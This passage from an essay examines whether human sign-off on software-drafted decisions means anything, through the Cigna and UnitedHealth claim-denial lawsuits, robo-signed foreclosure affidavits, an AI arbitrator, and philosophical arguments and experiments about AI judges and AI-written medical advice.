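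Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software checks claims against this list, and if the diagnosis doesn't match the procedure, it sends the claim to a medical director as a proposed refusal. Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they approved these refusals in batches without opening a file. One said it took ten seconds to do 50. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

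At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours. At one minute per claim, she would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

The system made it worthwhile to refuse small bills. An ordinary refusal passes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without question. In 2014 its officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that Cigna would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per refusal, and they added the test. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

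Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. The reasoning was poor, but van Terheyden now had a stated reason he could dispute. An outside doctor then overruled Cigna, and it paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't cause anyone to go without care. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. It also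 disputed the 1.2-second figure.

### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. That November, UnitedHealth customers, and the families of customers who had died, sued the company in Minnesota. Judges in both cases have ruled on motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so neither ruling establishes that an insurer let a program decide.

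Judge Dale Drozd determined that three of the six plaintiffs suing Cigna, including the woman the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

He also dismissed the plaintiffs' demand for the benefits themselves, because none of them had identified a term in their plan entitling them to payment. But he let the other three argue that Cigna had promised them a decision by a medical director and hadn't provided one. Cigna replied that its doctors were the people using the system. Drozd thought that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

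So a patient may have a valid complaint that no doctor decided her case, even if she can't show that a doctor should have decided it in her favour. This gives the constitutive view only limited support, because Drozd was enforcing what Cigna's plans promised and what a California statute required. An insurer that had openly promised a decision by software would not have broken its promise by leaving out the doctor.

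Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The word matters little, since software that looks up pairs of codes in a list is very simple. Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left in August 2026. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29 to represent everyone PxDx affected, with the last arguments on that request to follow in March 2027.

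The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing her with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that federal Medicare law displaced five of the seven claims. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told its customers in writing that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions.

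The same court's *Order* (2026) of March 9 requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The order does not decide whether the program did replace them. In August, more than a year after the deadline, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

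Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% error rate critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and describes only refusals that patients challenged. The plaintiffs say that about 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of those won. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%.

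The two programs may have weakened the doctor's role in different ways. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, the health news site STAT reported that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. If that is right, an employee could have studied a patient's file carefully and still had almost no freedom to disagree. Cigna's doctors were apparently free to disagree but didn't have enough time to do so.

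### What a signature certifies

People who receive a refusal signed by a doctor normally infer four things from the signature:

- identity: the named person signed it, and not somebody else;
- standing: she had the authority to refuse the claim;
- examination: she looked at the case closely enough to have reasons;
- willingness to answer: she will explain the refusal, and change it if she was wrong.

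Anyone can check the first two fairly easily, from a login record and a register of licensed doctors. But the signature doesn't show how much examination took place, because a click looks the same after a second of reading as after an hour. This helps explain how Cigna could use PxDx for more than a decade before the public heard of it.

How much examination a signature implies depends on what the signature is for. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned, with one signature, nearly everyone who had illegally avoided the draft during the Vietnam War. People didn't expect him to have read thousands of files, because he was openly deciding about a whole class of people.

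Cigna's best defence is similar. Its doctors wrote coverage policies from the medical literature, and one could say that they made the real judgment then, once, for every patient with the same codes. But in its letter to van Terheyden, Cigna told him that his own test was medically unnecessary, rather than informing him of a policy about codes. According to ProPublica, the doctor whose signature was on the letter had seen nothing about him that could show whether the test was necessary.

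### Acts performed with documents

The philosopher Barry Smith thinks that speech act theory neglects documents. Unlike spoken words, a document lasts, and people can fill it in, sign, stamp, copy or file it, or attach it to another document. Smith calls these document acts. People use them to create debts, titles and permits that outlast the occasion and can bind strangers. The signature ties the document to a particular person, who need not be present when somebody uses it.

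The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, who has exchanged ideas with Smith, goes further and proposes in *Documentality* that a social object, such as a marriage or a debt, is a recorded act. The act must involve at least two people, or a person and a machine to which somebody has delegated the task, and it must be recorded on paper, in a computer or at least in people's memories. Ferraris offers this in place of Searle's formula for institutional facts.

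These theories explain why an unread refusal still takes effect. Once Cigna issues the letter, it doesn't pay, the clinic may bill the patient, and the patient has to appeal if he wants the money. None of this depends on what the doctor was thinking. One click can also complete 50 documents, each affecting a different person, which is hard to do by talking.

But the theories are little help in deciding whether to trust the document, because a recorded act can be careless. People accept signed documents from strangers because they assume that most signers have done what the signature implies. An insurer that signs refusals without examining the claims is relying on other doctors' habit of checking before they sign to make its letters credible.

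### Bank employees who signed unread affidavits

American mortgage companies had the same problem in 2010, with no artificial intelligence involved. In many states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's house, and it can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The signer swears to have personal knowledge of the facts. After the housing crash, lenders needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

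Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania, testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. He didn't read most of their contents, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified that he had. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing", though people signed the documents by hand. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, obtained some of this testimony while defending Nicolle Bradbury against foreclosure. The judge set aside the ruling that had relied on Stephan's affidavit, found that the affidavit had been made in bad faith, and ordered payment of some of Bradbury's legal costs.

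Employees at a company called DocX signed one another's names, and the name "Linda Green" appeared in many handwritings on documents for many banks. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

The banks said these were paperwork errors, since nearly all the borrowers really had stopped paying. A former Cigna executive who helped build PxDx similarly said that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse. Both may be right about most cases, but an examination is meant to find the exceptions, and someone who skips it cannot know which cases those are.

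| What the signature should certify | PxDx refusal, as the plaintiffs describe it | Robo-signed affidavit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Not always |
| Standing | Yes, a licensed doctor | Sometimes invented |
| Examination | No | No |
| Willingness to answer | A colleague answers if the patient appeals | Only if a lawyer forces the signer to testify |

The lenders were also easier to catch than an insurer would be, because Stephan had explicitly sworn in the affidavit that he knew the facts, and his testimony proved that false. A doctor, however, can sign an insurer's refusal letter without stating that she has read the file.

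### Laws that require a doctor to decide

Several American states have responded to stories like van Terheyden's by allowing only clinicians to refuse care. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI to review claims, but the AI may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

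Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to individually review each refusal made on medical grounds, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland and Nebraska also passed laws.

California's experience gives some reason to doubt that requiring a doctor's decision ensures a proper review. Before SB 1120, its law already allowed only a licensed physician or competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's lawyers argue that PxDx complied because doctors approved every refusal. SB 1120's wording is better because it lists what the doctor must consider, so an insurer has a weaker defense if it can show only that a doctor clicked to approve. But a regulator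 still has to find out what happened between the software flagging a claim and the doctor refusing it.

Timing the reviews would expose the worst cases, though a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. Counting how often she disagrees with the software is also ambiguous, as with unchanged ECG reports, because the software may be right. A better test would be to plant some claims in the queue whose codes don't match the insurer's list but whose records plainly justify the treatment. A doctor will approve these claims if she reads the files and refuse them if she doesn't.

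If doctors had to really examine each claim before refusing it, insurers would also change which claims they refuse. At five minutes each, 300,000 refusals would occupy nearly 80 doctors full time for two months. If a proper review costs more than the bill, an insurer will often just pay, as Cigna used to. That is good for the patient, at least until premiums rise, but the law would then be discouraging small refusals by making them expensive, and few of these patients would get a doctor's judgment about their case.

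The state laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Federal law overrides much state regulation of private Medicare plans, as UnitedHealth's customers found.

### When the reviewer does look

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that such rules would work even if everyone obeyed them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a human to supervise a program. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human's involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People defer to programs too readily, and when they overrule one, they often make the result worse.

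He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let officials adopt a dubious program on the grounds that a human will check it, and then blame the human when the program goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the program at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve its use.

Green was writing about governments, but his argument applies at least as well to insurers, who save money when the reviewer agrees with a refusal. ProPublica's reporters described doctors who didn't look at the files. Green raises a different objection, because his evidence concerns people who do look and still miss the program's mistakes. A medical director who opened van Terheyden's file would have found it already marked for refusal and might have agreed, as the second Cigna doctor did.

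Examination can still work, since the outside reviewer also looked at the file and got it right. That reviewer worked for a different company and had no scorecard from Cigna, which sends its medical directors a monthly count of the PxDx cases they have cleared. A reviewer's independence and time may matter more than whether a human is present.

### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such a reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to a complex system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little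 practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice. This is roughly the reverse of a responsibility gap, since the public readily blames someone, but that person had little control.

Cigna's medical directors fit the description in part. They didn't write the list or set the pace, but patients see their names. Unlike the pilots, who had a few minutes to understand a confusing emergency, the doctors had months in which they could have refused to sign what they hadn't read. They also had professional licences and presumably other job prospects. They seem to deserve some blame, though less than the people who designed the work.

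Companies have also been blamed. The patients' lawsuit names Cigna's companies as defendants and none of the medical directors, and the mortgage servicers paid for robo-signing. The new laws could shift the blame onto doctors. If a statute requires a doctor to exercise independent judgment in every case, and her employer gives her 2,000 cases a day, she has to either break the law or miss her quota. A legislature that wants doctors to examine each case would do better to limit the caseload and penalise insurers that exceed it.

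### A bad judgment, a false statement or no judgment?

In Austin's terms, a refusal that a doctor signs without reading seems to be an abuse rather than a misfire. The doctor has the standing to refuse, she means to refuse everything in the batch, and the refusal takes effect. On this description, she has made a judgment, though a very bad one, and the proper remedy is an appeal.

Robo-signing suggests that the wrong is instead deception. Stephan's affidavits were false even if every borrower had defaulted, because he swore to knowledge he didn't have. Likewise, a doctor's signature implies that she examined the case. This explains why an insurer might deserve a penalty even for a correct refusal if the doctor signed it without reading the case, because the insurer deceived the patient about how it reached the decision.

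Drozd's ruling points to a third description. If the allegations are true, the program refused the claims and no doctor decided whether the care was medically necessary. The majority in Pintarich's case would probably have agreed that a doctor's conclusion was missing, because a doctor who never saw van Terheyden's name can hardly have reached one about his bones.

The descriptions don't conflict, because the letter, like the ophthalmologist's report, contains both an exercise of power and a finding. Cigna refused to pay, and that refusal stood until someone reversed it. The letter also presented a medical finding about van Terheyden. According to ProPublica, nobody had made that finding, though the signature implied that somebody had. An appeal deals with the refusal to pay, but the missing finding requires a doctor to examine the case for the first time. Drozd noted that courts can sometimes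 order an insurer to process a claim again, but the plaintiffs hadn't asked for this. They want him to stop the practice, and they want money back.

An insurer could refuse claims in bulk without pretending that a doctor had reviewed each one. It could write that the codes on the bill don't match its list, that no doctor has looked at the case, and that the patient's own doctor may correct the codes or send the records. Medicare already uses software to block claims with the wrong codes, without rejecting them on medical grounds. More patients would probably object if they knew that nobody had yet considered their case, so a company that expects only one in 20 to appeal has little reason to tell them.

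## Arbitration awards and court judgments drafted by software

Cigna's patients didn't know that software had proposed refusing their claims, but in a new kind of arbitration, both sides agree beforehand that software will draft the ruling and a person will sign it. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have an outsider settle it privately instead of going to court. An arbitrator's authority therefore comes from the parties' contract, whereas a judge's comes from the state.

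### A draft award and a human signature

In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers many of the country's arbitrations, introduced an "AI arbitrator". It handles construction disputes between two parties that turn on documents alone, with no live witnesses. Suppose that a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work, and the main contractor says the agreed price already covered it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the case goes through four steps:

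1. Both sides submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises the submissions, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award.

If either side objects to the software, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 real construction awards, according to Aceris Law. The AAA expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that the system's use was still limited, though the AAA hoped to extend it to consumer and employment disputes. Little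 has become public about the system's caseload since then, partly because arbitration is confidential.

The second step is a useful safeguard because it catches misunderstandings before anyone rules on the case. But the parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or changed nothing. The AAA could strengthen the human check by having arbitrators write down a provisional result before they open the draft.

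The AAA promises that "the decision—and accountability—stays human". In the United States, however, arbitrators have much the same immunity from lawsuits as judges. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg that courts can overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, misbehaved or was biased, and that they generally can't examine her reasoning. An arbitrator who signs a bad draft will therefore pay no damages, and courts will seldom overturn her award, although parties may avoid her in future. She mainly owes the parties reasons, but the software has already written those, so her accountability depends heavily on whether she has thought them through and agrees with them.

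Nevada has planned a similar system for disputed unemployment benefits. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling for a human referee to sign. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagrees has to revise the ruling, and the state agency then investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is quicker and avoids an investigation, so a busy referee has an incentive to agree. The agency could reduce that incentive by also investigating a random sample of rulings that referees left unchanged.

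### An award allegedly left to ChatGPT

John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, brought an arbitration claim against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. He said that Valve's monopoly had raised the prices he paid and that the company had sold him a defective game. The AAA's arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard LaPaglia's claim and 22 others over ten days in December 2024. The last brief arrived on December 23, and on January 7 Saydah issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour.

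In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. The Federal Arbitration Act allows this if arbitrators "exceeded their powers". *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, by LaPaglia's lawyer (Morrow, 2025), argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers by leaving the decision to AI. Valve's contract promised "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons, and LaPaglia had expected all of these from a human. The petition compared the case with one in which a court threw out an award because a member of the panel was an impostor. It also argued, on grounds unrelated to AI, that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent and had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share.

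The evidence that Saydah had used AI was circumstantial:

- The award contained facts that nobody had raised at the hearing and cited no source for them. For example, it said that the children's game Roblox was succeeding with "horror elements".
- During a break, Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
- He had also said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos, and he issued the award on the day he was due to leave.
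- A law clerk showed ChatGPT a paragraph of the award, and it replied that the text was probably AI-generated.

The last item is worth very little because chatbots are poor at recognising machine-written text. The stray facts are better evidence, but mostly that the arbitrator went beyond the record, which he could also have done by using a search engine or his own memory. The petition mentions in passing that the award never dealt with the defective game. If that is true, LaPaglia received no decision on that claim, whether the arbitrator or software wrote the award.

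Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the counsel who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had made up. It added that the petition itself misquoted a Virginia case from 1853. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, traced the quotation to an editor's note in an old printed edition, which an AI legal service had reproduced on its website.

On December 9, 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the amount in dispute didn't exceed $75,000, the threshold for federal courts to hear such cases. She didn't rule on whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered, and the dismissal left the award in place.

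Even if the court had reached the question, proof that ChatGPT drafted the award should not have been enough to set it aside. Law clerks draft many judges' opinions, and those opinions are just as binding. LaPaglia would have needed to show that Saydah never reached a conclusion of his own, as the majority found of the tax officer in Pintarich's case. That would be hard to prove, because arbitrators deliberate in private.

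His argument requires a human arbitrator only because he reads his contract as promising one. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg that the Act essentially tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. It is unclear whether that should include agreements to let a program decide, and she thinks an award that no human signed would be legally doubtful. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks federal law might override a complete ban on AI in arbitration.

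Courts can correct such mistakes more easily, because a judge can withdraw a faulty ruling. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Both later told the chairman of a Senate committee that someone in their chambers had used AI to draft the ruling.

### Judging a judge by the opinions

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the blog's post about LaPaglia, had earlier made perhaps the strongest case that it doesn't matter who or what writes a ruling. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that we should accept an AI judge if its opinions are at least as persuasive as those of the human judges it would replace.

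Volokh proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For questions of fact, he would use a different test, with recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth.

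He thinks any program that can write winning briefs could become a judge with one addition. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion the panel would find most persuasive.

Volokh uses persuasion as the standard because lawyers often disagree about which result is correct. An expert persuaded by an opinion believes that its result is right, so she can hardly say that its author is bad at judging. Law firms reason similarly when they promote a junior lawyer. Partners correct her drafts for years, then decide that her work is good enough to go out unchecked. On this view, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as "means to an end", the end being fair and sound results at a reasonable cost.

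Volokh's argument therefore doesn't require the judge to be human or accountable, and appeals matter only if they improve the results. It does require written reasons, since an AI judge has no character or reputation for anyone to trust. These reasons must support the result but needn't have produced it, and Volokh adds that human judges often can't be sure why they decided as they did. Good opinions would show that a program deserved to be a judge, but he accepts that the United States would have to amend its Constitution before one could take office.

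The weak point in the argument is the inference that a persuasive opinion is correct. Suppose a program's best opinion for a tenant would persuade 80% of the panel, and its best opinion for the landlord would persuade 85%. The program rules for the landlord. But the two figures add up to more than 100%, so many of the experts would have agreed with whichever opinion they read. They would be sincerely persuaded, but only because they hadn't read the best opinion for the other side. Volokh's test partly avoids this problem because some of the human judges may have ruled the other way, but they may not argue as well as the program. A fairer test would give the panel the program's best opinion for each side.

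In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024), the law professor Richard Re predicts that judges will use AI to make their opinions more persuasive, and that the public will grow more cynical to avoid being fooled. If anyone can produce a convincing opinion for either side in seconds, an opinion's persuasiveness is weaker evidence that it is right.

Volokh was speculating about future technology, much of which now exists. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) tells fellow trial lawyers that AI can already draft a tentative ruling or an appeal opinion competently. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written, ought to welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a program called Judge.AI applies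 them. People could also ask the program whether something they plan to do is legal, a service American federal courts refuse to provide.

### A judge who could be a defendant

A defendant might admire a program's opinions and still object that the program has never had to fear prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base a theory of democratic judgment on this objection. They argue that people who judge should be open to judgment themselves, which they call role-reversibility. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be put on trial. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, by contrast, knows that her neighbours could one day try her. She can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict becomes part of a community's rule over itself.

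Their main example is the criminal jury, which was a problem for the constitutive view because jurors neither explain their verdicts nor answer for their mistakes. Role-reversibility offers another source for a jury's authority. It requires the decision-maker to be human, or at least someone the courts could put on trial, but not to be accountable for the decision. A company that answered for all of its program's verdicts still wouldn't qualify to send people to prison, because the company itself couldn't be imprisoned.

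Human judges don't always meet the standard either. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and a male judge can't become a defendant under a law that punishes women for ending their pregnancies. If it is enough that the law would allow a judge to end up in the defendant's place, that possibility may not produce much sympathy. The argument also matters less for a construction dispute, where two companies mostly want to know who pays.

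Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, legislators who adopt such a program could later appear before it as defendants, so they have a reason to make sure it is fair. This is a good reply if the purpose of role-reversibility is to restrain whoever holds power. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean their argument to hold even if machines judge better in every practical respect.

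A follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten the sentences of offenders who show remorse, as some sentencing guidelines already tell judges to do. That would be mercy if mercy is just an outcome, but if mercy is something that one person shows another whose place she might have taken, the program is only applying a milder rule.

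### Answering for a ruling

In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian describes two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error, and hurries off without explaining anything. The other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with the patient, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that a program that replaced judges would have much the same faults as the first doctor, even if its rulings were correct.

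John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with the rule of law, the value that machines seem best able to serve. It requires, among other things, that officials apply the law they have announced. Human judges often do this unevenly. In one study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that an algorithm would treat identical applications identically. This is true of a fixed formula, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different days unless its operators prevent it.

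Tasioulas then asks why officials should apply the announced law. His answer is that doing so respects people's ability to weigh reasons and plan their lives, and this requires more of a judge than correct results:

- The judge should explain the ruling with the legal reasons that actually led to it. Tasioulas calls a justification made up afterwards "a fool's gold version" of this.
- She should be answerable for the ruling. A judge commits herself to following the law and to this decision in this case, so the losing party has someone who stands behind it.
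- There should be reciprocity, in which the judge and the citizen both guide their conduct by the same law and recognise that the other does too.

He accepts that people design a program, choose its training data and decide to use it. But they answer for the program to everyone it affects as a group, whereas a judge answers to a particular person for a particular ruling. The same difference separated a company's responsibility for an eye test from its responsibility for one woman's result.

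Tasioulas argues that people value such a judge, citing litigants who want their day in court although they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if the human might make more errors. He doesn't think this settles the matter, and concedes that better results may sometimes outweigh what is lost. He answers the objection that real judges fall short of his ideal by saying that a human judge, unlike a program, could at least live up to it.

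A judge is also less answerable to the losing party than Tasioulas suggests. She gives her reasons once, in the opinion, and the loser can't ask her for a fuller explanation. On appeal, other judges examine the opinion without her. Courts even issue unsigned opinions, which are just as binding. A program whose decisions could be appealed could reproduce much of this, but not the judge's commitment to the decision. Tasioulas's argument therefore needs an accountable agent, not just a route of appeal. He excludes machines because they can't step back and decide whether to commit themselves to the law. A machine that could do so might satisfy his requirement of answerability, though he bases reciprocity partly on shared humanity and membership of the same political community.

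His complaint about made-up justifications doesn't rule out the AAA's system. If an arbitrator checks the draft against the documents and finds it convincing, its reasons have led to her decision, even if they didn't produce the draft. She can then answer for the award as her own. If she signs without reading, the reasons have played no part in anyone's decision. Volokh could also welcome the careful arbitrator, at least until the program has proved good enough to decide cases itself. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2024), Stern, an appeal judge in New South Wales, observes a strong belief in most jurisdictions that, for now, AI should not replace judges' decisions.

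### A right to a human decision?

Some laws, the best known being Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, already give people a limited right to a human decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer's risk score must not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four justifications for such a right: that humans are more accurate, that people should be able to take part and hear reasons, that the state should reason about each person individually, and that machine decisions cause wider harm to society. He concludes that none supports a general right.

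Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also doubts that human and machine decisions are so different. People are involved in both, and the main difference is when they are involved. Tasioulas starts from the same fact but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks it matters that a person decides the particular case when it arises.

Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes and returned to human judgment, which found far fewer. Huq would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. This right would also protect privacy, equality and fair procedure. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk of reoffending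 do reoffend.

This right requires a route of appeal, but the decision-maker need not be human or accountable. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. Taylor needed someone with the power to correct the result, whether or not a person had produced it.

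Huq would keep machines away from morally charged judgments and from questions with nothing measurable to predict. He thought machine decisions were feasible mainly where there were many similar cases and plenty of past data, which excluded many trials. Language models have weakened that requirement, because they can apply a contract's terms to an unfamiliar dispute. But calibration is harder to define for their rulings. A prediction that a prisoner will reoffend can be checked after release, but no later event will show whether the subcontractor deserved the $40,000. The AAA could only ask experts whether they agreed with the award, much as in Volokh's test.

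The four arguments would treat three possible arrangements as follows:

| | Volokh | Brennan-Marquez and Henderson | Tasioulas | Huq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the draft carefully and signs it | Acceptable, but unnecessary once the program has passed the test | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, but no general right to it |
| A person signs the draft unread | Acceptable if the program has passed the test | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Acceptable only if the program suits the dispute and people can challenge its errors |
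| The program decides, and a human judge rehears any case on request | Acceptable if the program has passed the test | Satisfactory only for people who appeal | Satisfactory only for people who appeal | Acceptable if the program suits the dispute |

Volokh recommends trying AI judges in arbitration first, because the parties can consent to them. But losing parties have the least chance of an appeal in arbitration, so on Huq's view it is a poor place to try a program whose errors are still unknown. The AAA's optional rules already let parties take an award to a second panel of arbitrators, who can correct serious mistakes of law or fact. The AAA could provide such an appeal for every award its software drafts, though this would use up some of the time and money that the software saves.

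## Experiments that change only the named author

The offenders who preferred a human judge, even one who made more errors, may have imagined that a human would listen better than a machine. To isolate the effect of the author, psychologists show everyone the same text or outcome but tell different groups different things about who produced it.

### The same medical advice from a doctor or a chatbot

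*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind. Participants all read the same four short exchanges, in which someone asks an online health service about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. One group believed that a doctor had written the replies, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had checked and edited them, so only the third group's belief was roughly true.

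In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. They rated advice labelled as a doctor's as more reliable and more empathetic than the same advice under either of the other labels, but no easier to understand. The differences were between 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean that the label had no effect. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 1,230 people representative of the British population. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

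At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the (fictitious) service. The label made no clear difference: 19.3% saved the link to the doctor's service, 18.5% the chatbot's and 22.9% the joint one. This doesn't invalidate the other result, since people may be curious about a chatbot without being willing to follow its advice. But the ratings concerned imaginary patients, and no participant had to decide whether to have a colonoscopy.

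The joint label did no better than the chatbot alone, which suggests that people didn't mainly want someone to answer for the advice. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* makes accountability an even less likely explanation. Its 1,276 participants rated a physician's competence, trustworthiness and empathy lower if they learned that the physician used AI. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.16 when the AI helped with diagnosis, and to 3.32 when it only did administrative work, which leaves the physician just as accountable for diagnoses as before.

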